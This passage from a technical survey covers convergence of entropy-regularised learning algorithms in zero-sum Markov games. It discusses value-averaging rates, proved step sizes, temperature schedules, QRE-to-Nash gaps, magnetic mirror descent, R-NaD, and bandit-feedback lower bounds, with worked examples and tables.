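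V_{t+1} = (1−α)V_t + αF_{t+1}, where F_{t+1} = x̄_{t+1}ᵀ Q_{t+1} ȳ_{t+1} + τH(x̄_{t+1}) − τH(ȳ_{t+1}).

The rate is α = ητ. Reinforcement-learning researchers would call this an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

Since τ is below 1, the value estimate takes a smaller step than the policy. Unrolling step 4 shows that, apart from the initial term, V_t is a weighted average of past payoffs F_l with weights ητ(1−ητ)^(t−l). The regularised policy weights past Q-values in the same way, so policies and values both average over roughly the last 1/(ητ) rounds.

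### Why the value estimate should be slow

While the players are still learning, the payoff in any one round is a poor estimate of a state's value, but an average over many rounds can be a good one. In state Y above, the payoff swings evenly around the true value of 2. With η = 0.01, one full swing takes about 26 rounds, and a running average with α = 0.01 reduces the swings from ±1 to about ±0.04. The equilibrium probability in X then stays between 0.498 and 0.502.

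The proof contains a general version of this argument, which also explains the choice α = ητ. Fix one state, suppose for now that its Q-values are already correct, and let F* be its equilibrium soft value. Let K_t = KL(y*‖y_t) be the column player's divergence from its QRE policy. Leaving out some terms for errors in the predictions, which the proof absorbs by combining the two players' bounds, the payoff in round t satisfies

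F_t − F* ≤ (1/η)[(1−ητ)K_{t−1} − K_t].

For a single round, the right side can be large because of the factor 1/η. Now take the average that defines V_t, multiplying the bound for round l by ητ(1−ητ)^(t−l) and adding up. The K_l term from round l cancels the matching term from round l + 1, and only the ends remain:

τ(1−ητ)^t K_0 − τK_t ≤ τ(1−ητ)^t K_0.

This bound does not depend on how much the policies changed in between. The same argument for the row player gives a lower bound on the error.

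If α is larger than ητ, each K_l keeps a positive coefficient proportional to α − ητ, so the cancellation is incomplete and the policy errors affect the values. A smaller α would preserve the cancellation but slow the convergence of the values. Even if the players always played the QRE of the current Q-table, the worst-case error in V would shrink only to 1 − α(1−γ) times its previous size each round, because each new payoff still depends on the old value estimates. So α = ητ is the fastest constant rate at which the cancellation works.

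Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022), reach a similar conclusion for games with a finite horizon. Their framework allows any matrix-game algorithm in each state and any rate for the value updates. They prove that the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium if each player has low regret in every state, with rounds weighted as they are in the value average. This addresses the problem that low regret in every state does not guarantee low regret overall.

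Their condition also explains the problem with "eager" updates, where α = 1 and the Q-table always describes the current policies. All the weight then falls on the latest round, so low regret means that the current policies already nearly solve the current matrix game. The nested method meets this condition by running its inner loop, but a learner that makes one small policy update per round generally doesn't. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, independent natural policy gradient, which uses eager updates, converged much more slowly than their method with averaged values. They built the two-round test game for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

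### How the errors feed each other

In a real run the Q-values are wrong at first, and the policies and values have to improve together. The proof for the single-loop method tracks two errors. K_t is now the KL divergence of both players' policies from the QRE, averaged over states, and Δ_t is the error in the Q-table.

In a single-state game, the two players' payoff terms cancel because both players face the same matrix at every round and at equilibrium. Here they respond to Q_t while the QRE belongs to the correct table, which leaves an extra term of at most 2ηΔ. In outline, the policy error satisfies

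K_{t+1} ≤ (1−ητ)K_t + 2ηΔ_{t+1} + (a small multiple of how far the Q-table moved) − (roughly how far the predicted policies moved).

If the Q-error stayed at a constant Δ, this bound would let the policy error settle as high as 2Δ/τ. At τ = 0.1, a Q-error of 0.01 could leave a KL divergence of 0.2, so the values must converge as well.

The recursion for the Q-error comes from the averaging argument:

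Δ_{t+1} ≤ ((1+γ)/2) · (weighted average of past Δ_l, plus a small multiple of past movements of the Q-table) + 2(1−ητ)^t.

The factor (1+γ)/2 is below 1, so old errors shrink. It is larger than γ because the proof uses half of the gap between γ and 1 to absorb other terms.

The Q-table changes only because the policies change. Faster policy changes move the Q-table further, which raises the bound on the Q-error and, in turn, the bound on the policy error. The policy recursion also subtracts a term for policy movement, which can offset this increase. In the combined bound, the increase has a coefficient of about 31,250ηC/(1−γ)³ and the subtracted term has a coefficient of about 1, so the step size η must be small enough to keep the first coefficient below the second.

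The concentrability coefficient C is the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can raise the probability of being in some state above its starting probability. It appears because the policy recursion averages over states, but play may concentrate on the state whose policy is changing most. If the starting distribution is uniform over |S| states, C is at most |S|. It can be much smaller if the transitions are random enough that no policy can steer play into one particular state.

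### The theorems and their constants

For rewards between 0 and 1 and τ at most 1/(log m + log n), where m and n are the players' numbers of actions, Cen and colleagues prove the following in the discounted case. If η ≤ (1−γ)³/(32,000|S|) and α = ητ, the average KL divergence from the QRE after t rounds is at most

(3,000/((1−γ)²τ)) · (1 − (1−γ)ητ/4)^t.

The Q-error and the regularised duality gap shrink at the same rate, with larger constants in front. The bounds hold at every round, for the policies that the players are using at the time. With the largest permitted step size, the number of rounds needed to reach a regularised duality gap of ε is of order

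|S|/((1−γ)⁴τ) · log(1/ε),

up to logarithmic factors.

The finite-horizon version of the method keeps separate policies and values for each of the H rounds of play. Its theorem allows η up to 1/(8H), and the number of iterations is of order

H²/τ · log(1/ε),

again up to logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear. The step size can be larger because the errors cannot travel in a circle. In the last round of play, the Q-values are just the rewards, so they are correct after one iteration. The policies for that round can then settle, which lets the values for the round before it settle, and so on back to the start. The bound for round h of play accordingly begins to shrink only after (H−h)·log H/(ητ) iterations. It also contains a factor of t^(H−h), which grows with the number of iterations but eventually loses to the exponential decay.

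Both results have the same form, but their constants are very different. The next table uses τ = 0.1, ten states and ten actions per player, with γ = 0.9 in the discounted games and H = 10 in the finite-horizon one. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of about ten rounds, so the problems are similar in size. The last column gives the number of iterations the proved bound on the Q-error takes to fall to 0.02 (for the single-loop discounted method, the error is averaged over states).

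| Method | Proved step size | Iterations to a Q-error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, discounted | 0.04 | 215,000 |
| Single-loop, discounted | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 trillion |
| Single-loop, finite horizon | 0.0125 | 103,000 |

In the single-loop discounted case, the error bound falls by a factor of e once every 1.3 × 10¹¹ iterations. At a million iterations per second, the run in the table would take 55 days, while the other two runs would finish in a fraction of a second. The bound is also uninformative for a long time. It starts at 3 million, although the uniform starting policies have a KL divergence of at most 4.6 from the QRE, and takes about 1.7 trillion iterations to fall to 4.6.

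These numbers reflect the proof much more than the algorithm. If the running example is repeated forever in a single state, with its payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the players' current actions don't affect the value of the future, so the future adds the same constant to every entry of the Q-table. Adding a constant doesn't affect the update, so the policies evolve exactly as in the single-state game, where the theorem for OMWU allows η = 0.5. The Markov-game theorem allows only 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 16 million times smaller. This case is easy because changes in the values can't affect the policies, but it shows that the limit can be far stricter than necessary.

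So a sensible practitioner would ignore the proved step size and try something like 0.01. The theorem then no longer applies, and the practitioner has to measure convergence instead of assuming it. The theorem does show that, in every zero-sum discounted game, the single-loop method converges for some positive step size, and that the number of iterations grows only polynomially with the number of states and the effective horizon. Cen and colleagues list as an open question whether a much larger step size is safe in every game, at least for players without some advance knowledge of the game.

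The constants also affect comparisons between methods. In optimisation, "linear convergence" means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, whether it halves every ten iterations or every hundred billion. Order-of-magnitude formulas omit constants such as 32,000, and here the omitted constants account for most of the gap between the nested and single-loop methods.

### How earlier methods handled moving values

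Earlier policy-gradient methods for zero-sum Markov games had already avoided nested loops, but they had other drawbacks. Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich (2020) gave the two players very different learning rates. The fast player can then stay close to a best response, so the slow player in effect learns against its worst-case opponent. The method works with independent players and takes a polynomial number of iterations, but its guarantee covers only one player. Someone also has to decide which player learns slowly, and the faster opponent can exploit that player during training.

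Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors (2021) gave both players the same learning rate. They used optimistic gradient steps, projected onto the simplex, and a slowly moving value estimate. Cen and colleagues took the idea of the slow estimate from them. In Wei's method the value rate decreases over time, and with γ = 0.9 it is 21/(20+t), or about 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 after a million. The proof needs this decrease, which rules out the steady exponential convergence that a constant α makes possible. Wei and co-authors prove that the duality gap converges on average over rounds, and that the latest policies approach the set of Nash equilibria. The bound for the latest policies is much weaker, because it grows like 1/(1−γ)¹⁶ and contains a constant that depends on the game and may be tiny.

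For finite-horizon games, Zhang and colleagues and, separately, Yang and Ma (2022) combined optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with slow value updates. Zhang and colleagues proved that the duality gap of the average policies falls like T^(−5/6) after T iterations, and like 1/T with a modified value update. Yang and Ma proved a 1/T rate without the modification. These guarantees apply to a weighted average of each state's policies, whereas the entropy-regularised method reaches a comparable rate for the latest policies once τ is small enough for the QRE to be close to a Nash equilibrium.

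### What the players need to know

All of these full-information results assume that each player receives its exact marginal Q-values in every state, including rarely visited ones, and in every round. Computing them exactly requires knowing the rewards, the transition probabilities and the opponent's policy.

The value update requires more information. In step 4, the row player can compute the term x̄ᵀQȳ from its own policy and its marginal Q-values, and it knows its own entropy. It cannot compute H(ȳ), the entropy of the column player's policy, because that depends on probabilities it never sees. So in every round, each player must send the other the entropy of its current policy at every state. This is only one number per state, but it means the method isn't independent learning in the strict sense, where players observe nothing of one another's policies.

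Leaving out the opponent's entropy would remove a term that can be as large as τ log n/(1−γ) over an infinite horizon. With τ = 0.1, ten actions and γ = 0.9, that is 2.3, in a game whose values lie between 0 and 10. The proof also relies on the two players' soft values adding up to zero, which they would no longer do. Cen and colleagues leave open whether players could drop the entropy terms from the value update and still converge.

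## Choosing the temperature, and getting from the regularised equilibrium to Nash

The guarantees so far are for convergence to the QRE, which differs from a Nash equilibrium. A higher temperature makes learning faster but usually moves the QRE further from Nash, so the right temperature depends on what the policies are for.

### When the QRE is the goal

An economist who models people's mistakes wants the QRE itself and fits τ to how people behave, as in the experiments described earlier. A designer may also want a program that plays like a person. Sokota and colleagues discuss piKL (Jacob et al., 2022), a method that draws the policy towards one learned by imitation.

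The QRE is also robust in a precise sense. For any policy π over n actions in a single state,

⟨Q, π⟩ + τH(π) − τ log n = min over b of ⟨Q + b, π⟩, subject to (1/n) Σ exp(−b(a)/τ) = 1.

Here an adversary sees π and changes the payoff of each action a by b(a). The constraint forces it to raise some payoffs if it lowers others. With two actions and τ = 1, for example, it can lower one payoff by 0.588 if it raises the other by 1.609. The softmax policy maximises the left side, so it has the best worst-case payoff against such changes. At a QRE, each player's policy has this guarantee against errors in its own payoffs, given the other players' policies.

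In zero-sum games the QRE is also unique, so two training runs with the same τ should end at the same policies. This check doesn't work for Nash equilibria when a game has several of them.

A program that must hold up against the strongest possible opponent needs a Nash equilibrium, and here the entropy term serves only to make learning converge. The designer then has to know how much a QRE player can lose.

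### How far a QRE is from Nash

Take a two-player zero-sum Markov game in which the players have |A| and |B| actions. In any round, a player's entropy lies between zero and the logarithm of its number of actions. Over a discounted game, the row player's entropy terms therefore add between 0 and τ log|A|/(1−γ) to its value, and the column player's subtract between 0 and τ log|B|/(1−γ). So for any policies and any deviations π_1′ and π_2′,

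V(π_1′, π_2) ≤ V_τ(π_1′, π_2) + τ log|B|/(1−γ),

V(π_1, π_2′) ≥ V_τ(π_1, π_2′) − τ log|A|/(1−γ).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

duality gap ≤ regularised duality gap + τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1−γ).

At a QRE the regularised gap is zero, so the last term bounds the whole loss.

In the running example at τ = 1, the QRE is (0.489, 0.391). The row player could earn 0.218 by switching to its second action, and the column player could hold the row player to 0.023 by switching to its own second action. The gap is therefore 0.195, about a seventh of the bound 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386.

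An exact formula for single-state games shows why the bound is loose. At a QRE, Q(a) equals τ log π(a) plus a constant, so the best action is also the most probable one. A player that switches to it gains

τ Σ π(a) log(π_max/π(a)),

where π_max is the largest probability. This is small for a nearly uniform policy, since all the ratios are close to 1, and also for a nearly deterministic one, since the other actions have little weight. The largest possible gain is 0.278τ with two actions and about 0.60τ with four, compared with 0.693τ and 1.386τ in the bound.

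| Temperature τ | Gap at the QRE | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.0139 |

At low temperatures, the gap in this game is about 0.324τ. A designer who can compute the gap directly may therefore use a temperature four times the one given by the bound.

### Fixing a small temperature

To guarantee a duality gap of at most ε, Cen and colleagues allow half of it for the bias and half for unfinished learning. The rule is

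τ = (1−γ)ε / (2(log|A| + log|B|)).

With γ = 0.9, four actions per player and ε = 0.1, this gives τ ≈ 0.0018.

At this temperature, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the nested method may use a step size of about 0.05. The bound on the KL divergence then shrinks by only about 0.009% per round, so each inner loop needs about 25,600 rounds to cut it tenfold. At τ = 0.1, it needs about 520 rounds.

In the running example, the rule gives τ = 0.0036 for a gap of 0.01, and the theorem for OMWU then guarantees that gap within about 15,300 rounds. Plain multiplicative weights needs up to 250,000 rounds, and only its average policies reach the gap. For a gap of 0.001, the two figures are about 230,000 and 25 million. Convergence to the QRE is exponential, but a smaller gap ε also needs a lower temperature, so the number of rounds needed to get within ε of Nash grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.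 The single-loop method has the same dependence on ε.

Fixing τ in advance also fixes the final accuracy. A low τ slows convergence from the first round, when the learner's policies are still far from any equilibrium and a higher temperature would work better.

### Lowering the temperature during learning

An alternative is to start with a high temperature and reduce it. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse two schedules for this. Their players take turns making policy-gradient steps on softmax parameters, without the natural-gradient correction or optimism, and the row player takes much smaller steps than the column player.

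At a fixed temperature, the players' policies provably converge to the QRE at an exponential rate if they start close enough to it. A high initial temperature meets this condition because the QRE is then nearly uniform, and so is the starting policy. Each temperature reduction must be small enough that the previous policies are still close enough to the new QRE.

In the first schedule, the players hold τ constant for a while, multiply it by a factor below 1, and repeat. The time spent at each temperature grows like 1/τ³, and the total number of gradient steps is of order 1/ε³. The factor for which convergence is proved can be very close to 1. It is about 0.99992 for a game with two states, two actions per player, γ = 0.9, a uniform starting distribution and no equilibrium probability below 0.4, so halving the temperature takes about 9,000 reductions.

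The other schedule sets the temperature at step k in proportion to k^(−1/3) and the row player's step size in proportion to k^(−2/3). The error then falls like k^(−1/3). The number of steps needed is of the same order as under the first schedule, but the designer doesn't have to choose a target accuracy or the length of each stage. Under either schedule, ten times the accuracy takes about a thousand times as many steps. Much of the gap between this rate and the 1/ε rate of Cen and colleagues comes from the update itself, so comparing the two is not a fair test of lowering the temperature.

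The guarantee also protects only the row player. It bounds how much the row player's policy can lose to a best reply, and how far the column player's policy is from being a best reply. In the running example, when the row player uses its equilibrium probability of 0.4, every column policy is a best reply. A column player that always chose its first action would therefore meet both criteria perfectly, although the row player could then earn 2 instead of 0.2 by changing its policy.

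Another restriction is that every action must keep at least some fixed probability in the QRE at every temperature, which rules out games whose Nash equilibrium gives some action zero probability. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of the proof. They ran the second schedule on a small game with a deterministic equilibrium, and it still converged. In a game with two states and a fully mixed equilibrium, the policies oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 of the 50,000 steps. Without entropy regularisation, the latest policies did not converge. These are tiny games, and τ was still 0.027 at the end of the run.

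### Moving the reference policy

A learner can also keep the temperature high and regularise towards a reference policy π_ref instead of using entropy, which makes the fixed point π ∝ π_ref exp(Q/τ). The players find this equilibrium, make it their new reference, and repeat. If the reference stops changing, then π ∝ π exp(Q/τ), so all actions a player uses have the same Q-value. An unused action with a higher Q-value would have grown from any positive starting probability, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

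For a matrix game, one can show that each stage makes progress. Write z_ref for the two reference policies and z′ for the new equilibrium. The conditions for z′ are exactly the implicit update from the single-state section, without entropy and with step size 1/τ. Taking products as before, and using the fact that neither player can gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium z*, gives

KL(z*‖z′) ≤ KL(z*‖z_ref) − KL(z′‖z_ref).

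Every stage reduces the divergence from Nash by at least the distance the policies moved. The players can't compute the implicit update directly, but they can solve for it with an inner loop of regularised learning.

In the running example with τ = 1 throughout, the stages go as follows.

| Stage | Policies (p, q) | KL divergence from Nash | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even start | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.0403 | 0.500 |
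| 1 | (0.489, 0.391) | 0.0160 | 0.195 |
| 2 | (0.432, 0.354) | 0.0066 | 0.155 |
| 3 | (0.390, 0.366) | 0.0027 | 0.099 |
| 4 | (0.379, 0.391) | 0.0011 | 0.083 |

The first stage ends at the ordinary QRE because its reference is uniform. Each later stage cuts the KL divergence to about 41% of its previous value, and the gap falls below 0.01 after about eight stages. The simple update takes about 18 rounds to cut the error of one stage a hundredfold, so the whole run takes about 150 rounds. At a fixed temperature of 0.03, where the QRE has a gap of 0.01, the simple update needs about 7,400 rounds to cut its error tenfold.

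### Regularised Nash dynamics and DeepNash

Julien Perolat and co-authors (2021) built regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) on this idea. As Holeček and Lisý (2026) describe it in *NashDreamer*, the method changes the rewards instead of the update rule. If the players take actions a_1 and a_2, the row player's reward becomes

r − τ log(π_1(a_1)/π_1,ref(a_1)) + τ log(π_2(a_2)/π_2,ref(a_2)),

and the column player receives the negative. The row player pays for drifting away from its reference and collects when its opponent drifts, so the game stays zero-sum. From time to time, both players replace their references with their current policies.

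This version does not suit strictly independent learners, because each player's reward includes the opponent's action probability. Sokota and colleagues add that it requires estimating a sum that grows without limit, which is hard for a neural network to learn.

DeepNash (Perolat et al., 2022) combines R-NaD with neural networks and a correction for data from older policies. It reached human expert level at Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces.

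### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the exact regularised update from earlier, can also use any of these routes. With a reference policy as its magnet, it reads

π_{t+1} ∝ [π_t · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(ηQ)]^(1/(1+ητ)).

It computes one payoff vector per round and makes no prediction. To see why it converges anyway, let z′ be the players' next policies and z* the regularised equilibrium. The products used for the earlier proofs now give

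(1+ητ)KL(z*‖z′) + KL(z′‖z) + ητKL(z′‖z*) = KL(z*‖z) + E,

where E is the error from responding to the opponent's old policy:

E = η⟨A(y − y′), x′ − x*⟩ − η⟨Aᵀ(x − x′), y′ − y*⟩.

If L is the largest absolute payoff, Pinsker's inequality gives E ≤ KL(z′‖z) + η²L²KL(z′‖z*). The terms on the left absorb both parts when η²L² ≤ ητ, that is, when

η ≤ τ/L².

Each round then divides the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ. In a matrix game, the condition is the drawback of not using optimism, because it forces the step size to shrink with the temperature. In the running example, L is 1.5 after the usual shift, and cutting the error tenfold takes at most 13 rounds at τ = 1 but about 104,000 at τ = 0.01. The guarantees for OMWU are 26 and 2,760 rounds. MMD is therefore attractive mainly when the temperature can stay high.

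Sokota and colleagues tested MMD on four matrix games taken from Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. MMD and the two algorithms of Cen and colleagues all converged exponentially. Sokota and colleagues also tried two ways of reaching Nash in small poker and dice games: lowering the temperature and step size together, and holding both constant while the magnet trailed behind the current policy. Both matched or beat counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard tabular method for such games, but CFR+, an improved version, did best. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the 2021 method of Perolat and co-authors took about 200,000.

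Exploitability here is half the duality gap. Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence proof for MMD with a moving magnet or a falling temperature, so these experiments go beyond the theory. The inequality for moving references covers single-state games in which the players solve every stage exactly.

### Neural networks and hidden information

The poker, dice and board games in these tests have hidden information, so the theorems for Markov games in which both players see the state do not cover them. A poker player, for example, sees only its own cards and the betting. Its policy must depend on everything it has observed, and its Q-values depend on how likely each hidden hand is given the opponent's past play.

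Sokota and colleagues prove exponential convergence to a QRE if the players run MMD on the probabilities of whole sequences of their own moves. Neural networks usually learn from Q-values at each decision instead. For that setting, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method comes close to a regularised equilibrium at some point in the run, though not necessarily at the end.

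Sokota and colleagues also trained networks on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a 3×3 version of the board game Hex, both with hidden moves. Networks trained with MMD were much harder to exploit than those trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO did not reliably improve with more training, which seemed to support the common view that ordinary policy gradients fail in such games.

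Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the PPO baselines had used too little entropy. They compared seven algorithms on Liar's Dice and two versions each of hidden-move Hex and Tic-Tac-Toe. Three were policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and MMD). The other four were R-NaD and methods based on fictitious play, CFR and double oracle, which repeatedly adds a best reply to a growing set of policies. Although the games have between 6 and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart), the team computed exploitability exactly.

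The study ran 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total. PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well, and no other method beat them. R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. The best entropy coefficients lay between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven popular libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. These coefficients can't be used in the bias bound, because the PPO code first rescales the estimated advantages of actions, which changes the units of τ.

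The learned policies are far from equilibrium. After 10 million steps, MMD had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in the harder Hex variant, where 1 is the worst possible score. These estimates come from a trained opponent that may have missed better replies. A table-based variant of CFR reached 0.0004 and 0.001 after 512 iterations, but it needs the full rules of the game and enough memory for every information state. Only a tenth of the settings for the double-oracle method scored below 0.79 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and below 0.75 in the Hex variant.

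Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are alike, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that all the algorithms were still improving when training stopped. Their results are good evidence that a well-tuned simple method is a serious baseline, but weaker evidence that R-NaD is worse in general.

NashDreamer adds a learned simulator to an existing method so that the players need fewer real games. The simulator sees both players' actions during training, so this is not independent learning. On two larger games, Holeček and Lisý estimated NashDreamer's duality gap, where lower is better, by training PPO opponents against the finished policies. Each estimate is a lower bound on the true gap.

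| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| MMD with simulator | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| R-NaD with simulator | 0.168 | 1.169 |

R-NaD did much better in Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, and MMD did better in Battleship. Holeček and Lisý point out that their version of MMD keeps a fixed uniform magnet, so it converges to a QRE and remains exploitable however long it trains. Among single-state games, the only exceptions are those where uniform play is a Nash equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors.

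The Goofspiel scores fit this explanation, since MMD without the simulator barely improved over the last third of training, from 0.741 to 0.732. This is not proof, because Holeček and Lisý used the same MMD settings for every game, and a lower temperature might have helped. In Battleship, MMD's score was still falling, from 1.161 to 1.022, so the fixed magnet was probably not yet limiting it.

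## Learning from sampled play

The convergence theorems so far assume exact Q-values. Under bandit feedback, a player must estimate them from its own actions, its rewards and the states it visits. Its estimates are least accurate for the actions it rarely takes.

### Estimating every action from one reward

Take a single state, in which a player samples action a_t from its policy π and receives reward r. The importance-weighted estimate of its Q-values is

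Q̂(a) = r/π(a) if a = a_t, and Q̂(a) = 0 for every other action.

The player takes action a with probability π(a), so the estimate averages π(a) · Q(a)/π(a) = Q(a). Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the player does something else. The variance is

E[r² | a]/π(a) − Q(a)²,

which grows without limit as π(a) shrinks, unless the reward is always zero. In the running example, suppose the column player mixes evenly. The row player's first action then earns 2 or −1 with equal probability, so r² averages 2.5. The variance of Q̂ for that action is 4.75 if the row player takes it half the time, and about 250 if it takes it once in a hundred rounds.

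Multiplicative weights with these estimates is called EXP3. Its average policies still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds, despite the noise in the estimates. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and L̂ denotes their estimates, the second-order term in the regret bound is η² Σ π(a)L̂(a)². The factor π(a) cancels one of the two divisions by π(a) in L̂(a)², so the term averages at most η²|A| for |A| actions. The bound on expected regret is then 2√(T|A| log|A|). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960, compared with 303 for exact Q-values.

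The latest policy is more sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose an action has probability 0.01, the player happens to take it, and it loses 1. Dividing by the probability gives an estimated loss of 100, so with η = 0.1 the update multiplies the action's weight by e^(−10), which leaves a probability of about 0.00000045. At that probability the player would wait about two million rounds, on average, before trying the action again.

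### Ways to keep probabilities up

An entropy term raises the probability of such an action, but it doesn't guarantee a lower limit on that probability here. The earlier limit on log-ratios relied on bounded Q-values, and the sampled estimates are unbounded. Even with exact Q-values, a softmax gives poor actions very little probability. If two actions have payoffs that differ by 1 and τ = 0.1, the worse one gets a probability of 0.000045.

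Another remedy, implicit exploration, divides the loss by π(a) + β instead of π(a). The estimate then never exceeds 1/β, but on average it is too low, equalling half the true loss when π(a) = β. A designer can also set a minimum probability for every action, called an exploration floor, but the player will then sometimes choose bad actions deliberately.

A more thorough change is to replace negative entropy in mirror descent by the log barrier, ψ(p) = −Σ log p, which rises steeply as any probability nears zero. The same Lagrange calculation as before gives the update

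1/π_{t+1}(a) = 1/π_t(a) + ηL̂(a) + λ,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For an action that the player took, with loss ℓ, the first two terms add up to (1 + ηℓ)/π_t(a). Apart from the normalisation, one sample therefore changes an action's probability by a factor of at most 1 + η, however rare the action is. In the example above, the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0091.

The log barrier can also replace entropy in the players' objective. The best policy against fixed Q-values is then π(a) = τ/(λ − Q(a)), with a different λ. For the same two actions at τ = 0.1, the worse action gets 0.09. This makes exploration much easier, but a player with n actions may lose up to (n−1)τ, compared with at most τ log n with entropy. The equilibrium is also no longer a QRE in the softmax sense, although it too approaches Nash as τ falls.

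### Why the last iterate is slower than the average

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved the first finite last-iterate rate for bandit feedback in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. They showed that the duality gap in matrix games falls as t^(−1/8). The best lower bound at the time was t^(−1/2), and they left the optimal rate as an open question. Fiegel and colleagues later raised the lower bound to t^(−1/4) in *The Harder Path*.

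The proof uses a family of games with two actions per player. Each entry below is the probability that the row player loses 1 and the column player gains 1; otherwise both get 0.

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: first action | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row player: second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The row player knows the size of ε but not its sign. The column player's equilibrium policy is an even mixture for either sign. The row player's equilibrium probability of playing its first action is 1/(2−6ε), which is 0.515 for ε = 0.01 and 0.485 for ε = −0.01, so the row player has to learn the sign to play its equilibrium policy.

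If the column player chooses its first action with probability ½ + δ, the row player's expected losses are ½ + δ/3 − 2δε for its first action and ½ − δ/3 for its second. Changing the sign of ε changes the first loss by 4δε and does not change the second. Telling apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by d takes on the order of 1/d² tosses. If |ε| = 0.01, the row player therefore needs about 2,500 tries of its first action to learn the sign of ε when the column player always makes the same move (δ = ½), but about 6 million when δ = 0.01.

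At δ = 0, the row player learns nothing, because both of its actions then have fair coin-flip payoffs in both games. An opponent at equilibrium makes a player indifferent between its actions, which hides the payoff differences the player needs to learn its own equilibrium policy. Last-iterate convergence drives δ to zero, since the gap is at least proportional to |δ|. For the gap to be about f after T rounds, |δ| can be no larger than about f, and the row player must detect an ε of about the same size. Detecting it requires T(f · f)² to be at least a constant, so f is at least of order T^(−1/4). If only the average policies matter, the column player can keep δ large while the row player learns, and the same calculation gives T^(−1/2).

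If the players never see each other's actions, no pair of learners can keep the root-mean-square gap below t^(−1/4)/236 in all these games, even from some late round onwards and even if they share random numbers. At this rate, shrinking the gap tenfold takes ten thousand times as many rounds. The constant 1/236 is small, so the theorem limits how fast accuracy improves more than it limits any particular run.

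The lower bound is t^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap but t^(−1/3) for the expected gap. Fiegel and colleagues match both bounds with a simple scheme. In a fraction p of rounds, both players explore by running an ordinary low-regret method, whose gap may be large. In the other rounds, they play that method's average policies, whose gap is about 1/√(pt). The expected gap is about p + 1/√(pt), which is smallest when p is about t^(−1/3). For the root-mean-square gap, the exploring rounds contribute √p instead of p, so the best p is about t^(−1/2) and the gap is about t^(−1/4). The scheme needs a shared random number so that both players explore in the same rounds, and it still needs average policies.

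### Regularised multiplicative weights with estimates

Cai and colleagues (2023) use the regularised update with implicit exploration, a tiny probability floor and a temperature τ that falls like t^(−1/8). Implicit exploration with parameter β introduces a bias that adds about β/τ to the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium. They set β = t^(−3/8), so this term is about t^(−1/4). The gap can be as large as the square root of the divergence, so the bias can add about t^(−1/8) to the gap.

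Fiegel and colleagues showed that the bias is unnecessary. Their second algorithm stores a policy w_t for each player, and each round has two steps:

1. Shrink the stored policy towards uniform, π_t ∝ w_t^(1−ητ), and play π_t.
2. Update with the importance-weighted loss, w_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(−ηL̂).

Taken together, the steps are the regularised multiplicative-weights update. The order matters because the noise then enters weighted by the probabilities the player used for sampling, which cancels one division as in the regret bound. Let K_t be the stored policies' expected KL divergence from the QRE, for players with |A| and |B| actions. The payoff terms cancel on average as they do with exact feedback, and this leaves

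K_{t+1} ≤ (1−ητ)K_t + η²(|A|+|B|)/2.

With η = 2/(τ(t+1)), this gives K_t ≤ 2(|A|+|B|)/(τ²t).

The divergence from the QRE falls like 1/T after T rounds. With two actions each and τ = 0.1, it is below 0.01 after 80,000 rounds. The T^(−1/4) limit applies to learning a Nash equilibrium, where the error combines the distance to the QRE, about 1/(τ√T), with a bias of about τ. These are equal at τ ≈ T^(−1/4). For two actions each, the proved root-mean-square gap is 0.22 after a million rounds and 0.1 after 25 million. With exact Q-values, OMWU guarantees a gap of 0.01 in the running example within 15,300 rounds.

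This choice of τ requires fixing the length of the run in advance, and the guarantee is good only near the end. Fiegel and colleagues tried decreasing τ as t^(−1/4) during the run but could not prove convergence, because the regularised equilibrium can approach the Nash equilibrium too slowly when an equilibrium policy gives some action zero probability.

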